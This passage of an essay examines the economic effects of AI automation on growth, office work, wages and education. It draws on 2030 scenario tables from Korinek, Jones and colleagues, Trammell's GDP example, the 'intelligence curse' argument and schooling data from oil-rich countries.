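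We will not soon be able to tell from growth figures whether some essential tasks will always need people. In one set of simulations, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. The paths with full and incomplete automation look the same for about 75 years. In another set, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model stops applying. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 suggest that the slower set is too cautious, at least for research.

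### Office work now and in 2030

AI is still far from doing most office work in practice. The best recent estimate comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September. The paper divides occupations into "cognitive" ones (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. Tasks for which people make significant use of Claude take up 22% of working time in the cognitive occupations and 14% in the whole economy. Jones also wrote the study of weak links, and Restrepo advises Anthropic, so these sources are not fully independent.

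AI's share of the work is smaller than 22%, because most firms use it only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI about one in ten times such a task came up, so AI would be involved in about 2% of cognitive work (0.22 × 0.10). They call the 22% conservative. It counts a task at half weight if Claude only assists, and it measures what people use AI for, which is less than what AI can do. The data are also from late 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

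The three scenarios for 2030 differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, and how often it replaces people instead of helping them. The last row of the table is a separate calculation that multiplies a 10% loss of skill by cognitive workers' share of income, as in growth accounting.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work done with AI | – | 6% | 19% | 48% |
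| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Loss of output if cognitive workers were 10% less skilled | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

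In the extreme scenario, a 10% fall in office skills would reduce GDP by about half as much as it would without AI, and the 32% gain from AI would be far larger than the loss. The gain would also exceed the loss in the substantial scenario, but not in the modest one, where AI adds only 1.6% to GDP. However, a 10% fall by 2030 would be extraordinary, because the workforce changes slowly.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what the data already show, and more than one thought AI might speed up technological progress more than the model allows. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will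 show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing.

### Physical work and legal duties

The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. Without capable robots, AI makes designs, permits and plans plentiful, but the economy runs short of people to carry them out, so wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme scenario. The need for physical work seriously limits growth but does little to restore the value of office skills. Restrepo's long-run result assumes that computers will eventually control machines that can do physical work too, and it includes the energy they need in compute.

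Law can also require people to stay involved in a task that machines can do. American patent lawyers remain responsible for what they file, whoever drafted it. If a lawyer really has to check each document, a rule like this limits output to what lawyers can check. But AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for reports that they no longer read. A law that requires only a signature preserves jobs without preserving the skills they once required. Legislators can also change the rules, and they will have more reason to as the cost of keeping people involved grows.

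### Automation that lowers output

Automation might reduce output for a time. Suppose workers produce 100 and new machines add 10, but the machines push wages down so far that a fifth of the workers stop working. Output is then 90, and it recovers only when machines have replaced what the workers who stopped used to produce. Such a fall is more likely when investment is slow to respond. The Anthropic scenarios could not show such a fall, because they assume the labour force grows as usual whatever happens to wages.

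A fall in output would not necessarily stop automation. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, automation "breaks away" when the owners of machines and artificial labour can pay for the next step of automation from their own savings alone. Suppose a step lowers output from 100 to 98 but raises these owners' income from 40 to 50. If they save 30% of their income, their savings rise from 12 to 15, and they can afford more automation. The economy could therefore go on replacing people for a while even when it would produce more by keeping them.

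### Why GDP could mislead

GDP may also become a poor measure of what machines can do. Its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of each good's output, weighted by how much people spend on each good. When a good becomes very cheap, people may spend little on it, and further growth in its output then adds little to GDP growth.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an extreme example. An economy makes one good and grows by 2% a year. Full automation then speeds up production and makes a new good possible. After some years of rapid growth, output of the old good doubles every year while output of the new one stays constant. But people now spend only one sixty-seventh of their income on the old good, so GDP grows by 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5% a year. This is slower than before automation, although everyone is much better off.

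This resembles what economists call Baumol's cost disease, in which the industries that improve slowest come to dominate spending and hold back growth. In Trammell's example, however, no task needs a person, so slow GDP growth would not prove that human skill had become a bottleneck. To know that, economists would have to check whether people still make the goods that are holding back growth. Trammell regards the example as a warning about GDP and still thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably push growth above 10% a year.

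### The intelligence curse

Even if output no longer depended on human skills, someone would still have to decide whether to keep educating people. In a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and firms invest in people largely because they depend on them for income, and will invest less once AI supplies that income. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to develop badly.

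Firms have the clearest reason to cut training, since many already gain little from teaching beginners who may leave. The effect on a whole country is less obvious. When labour's share of income is 60%, making everyone 10% more skilled raises output by about 6%. In the extreme scenario, the share is 45.2% and the gain is 4.5%, but that is almost the same amount of money because the economy is 32% larger. Schooling would still pay for itself about as well on average, though less well if it prepared people for office jobs, where total pay is 31% lower than without AI.

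However, schools would face more competition for money. In the extreme scenario, the return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3% a year, so an education programme that returns 7% would go from being a better investment than a data centre to a worse one. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI could also neglect its schools without running short of money, which a government that relies on income tax cannot do for long.

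Rapid growth would at least make education easier to afford. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark said that such growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and that they should prepare to spend. The intelligence curse could still leave governments unwilling to spend on education, but voters who value education for its own sake could make them do so.

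### Schooling in oil-rich countries

The evidence from oil-rich countries is mixed. The economist Thorvaldur Gylfason found in 2001 that countries with a larger share of their wealth in natural resources spent less of their income on education and sent fewer pupils to secondary school. In 2006 Jean-Philippe Stijns found that countries with more resource wealth per person tended to have more schooling. The choice of measure could explain much of the disagreement. A poor country with few factories and weak schools has most of its wealth in natural resources even if it has little oil, so Gylfason's measure can make poverty look like an effect of resources.

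Test scores are also inconclusive about whether oil income harms education. In mathematics in PISA 2022, Norway scored 468, close to the OECD average of 472, while Qatar scored 414 and Saudi Arabia 389. The two Gulf states score far below other equally rich countries, as the resource curse would predict. But Qatar's score had risen almost 100 points from 318 in 2006, while the state was living off gas and oil. Norway was a democracy with good schools before it found oil, and its voters could insist on keeping them. Oil income seems to make it possible for a government to neglect education, but not inevitable.

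Qatar hires most of its workers from abroad, including engineers and doctors. Countries cannot all do this, so Qatar's wealth does not prove that countries in general can be rich without skilled citizens. If machines can do all essential work, though, every country could use AI instead of foreign workers.

In most oil-rich countries the state owns the oil, whereas private companies own most of the compute, so a government would have to tax them to fund itself from AI. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income. This would protect people's incomes but give them no new reason to learn skills.

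A government that let its schools decline because it expected full automation would be taking a large risk. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulations, it could take 75 years before anyone could tell from growth whether some essential tasks will always need people. By then, almost everyone who had learned those tasks before the schools declined would have retired.
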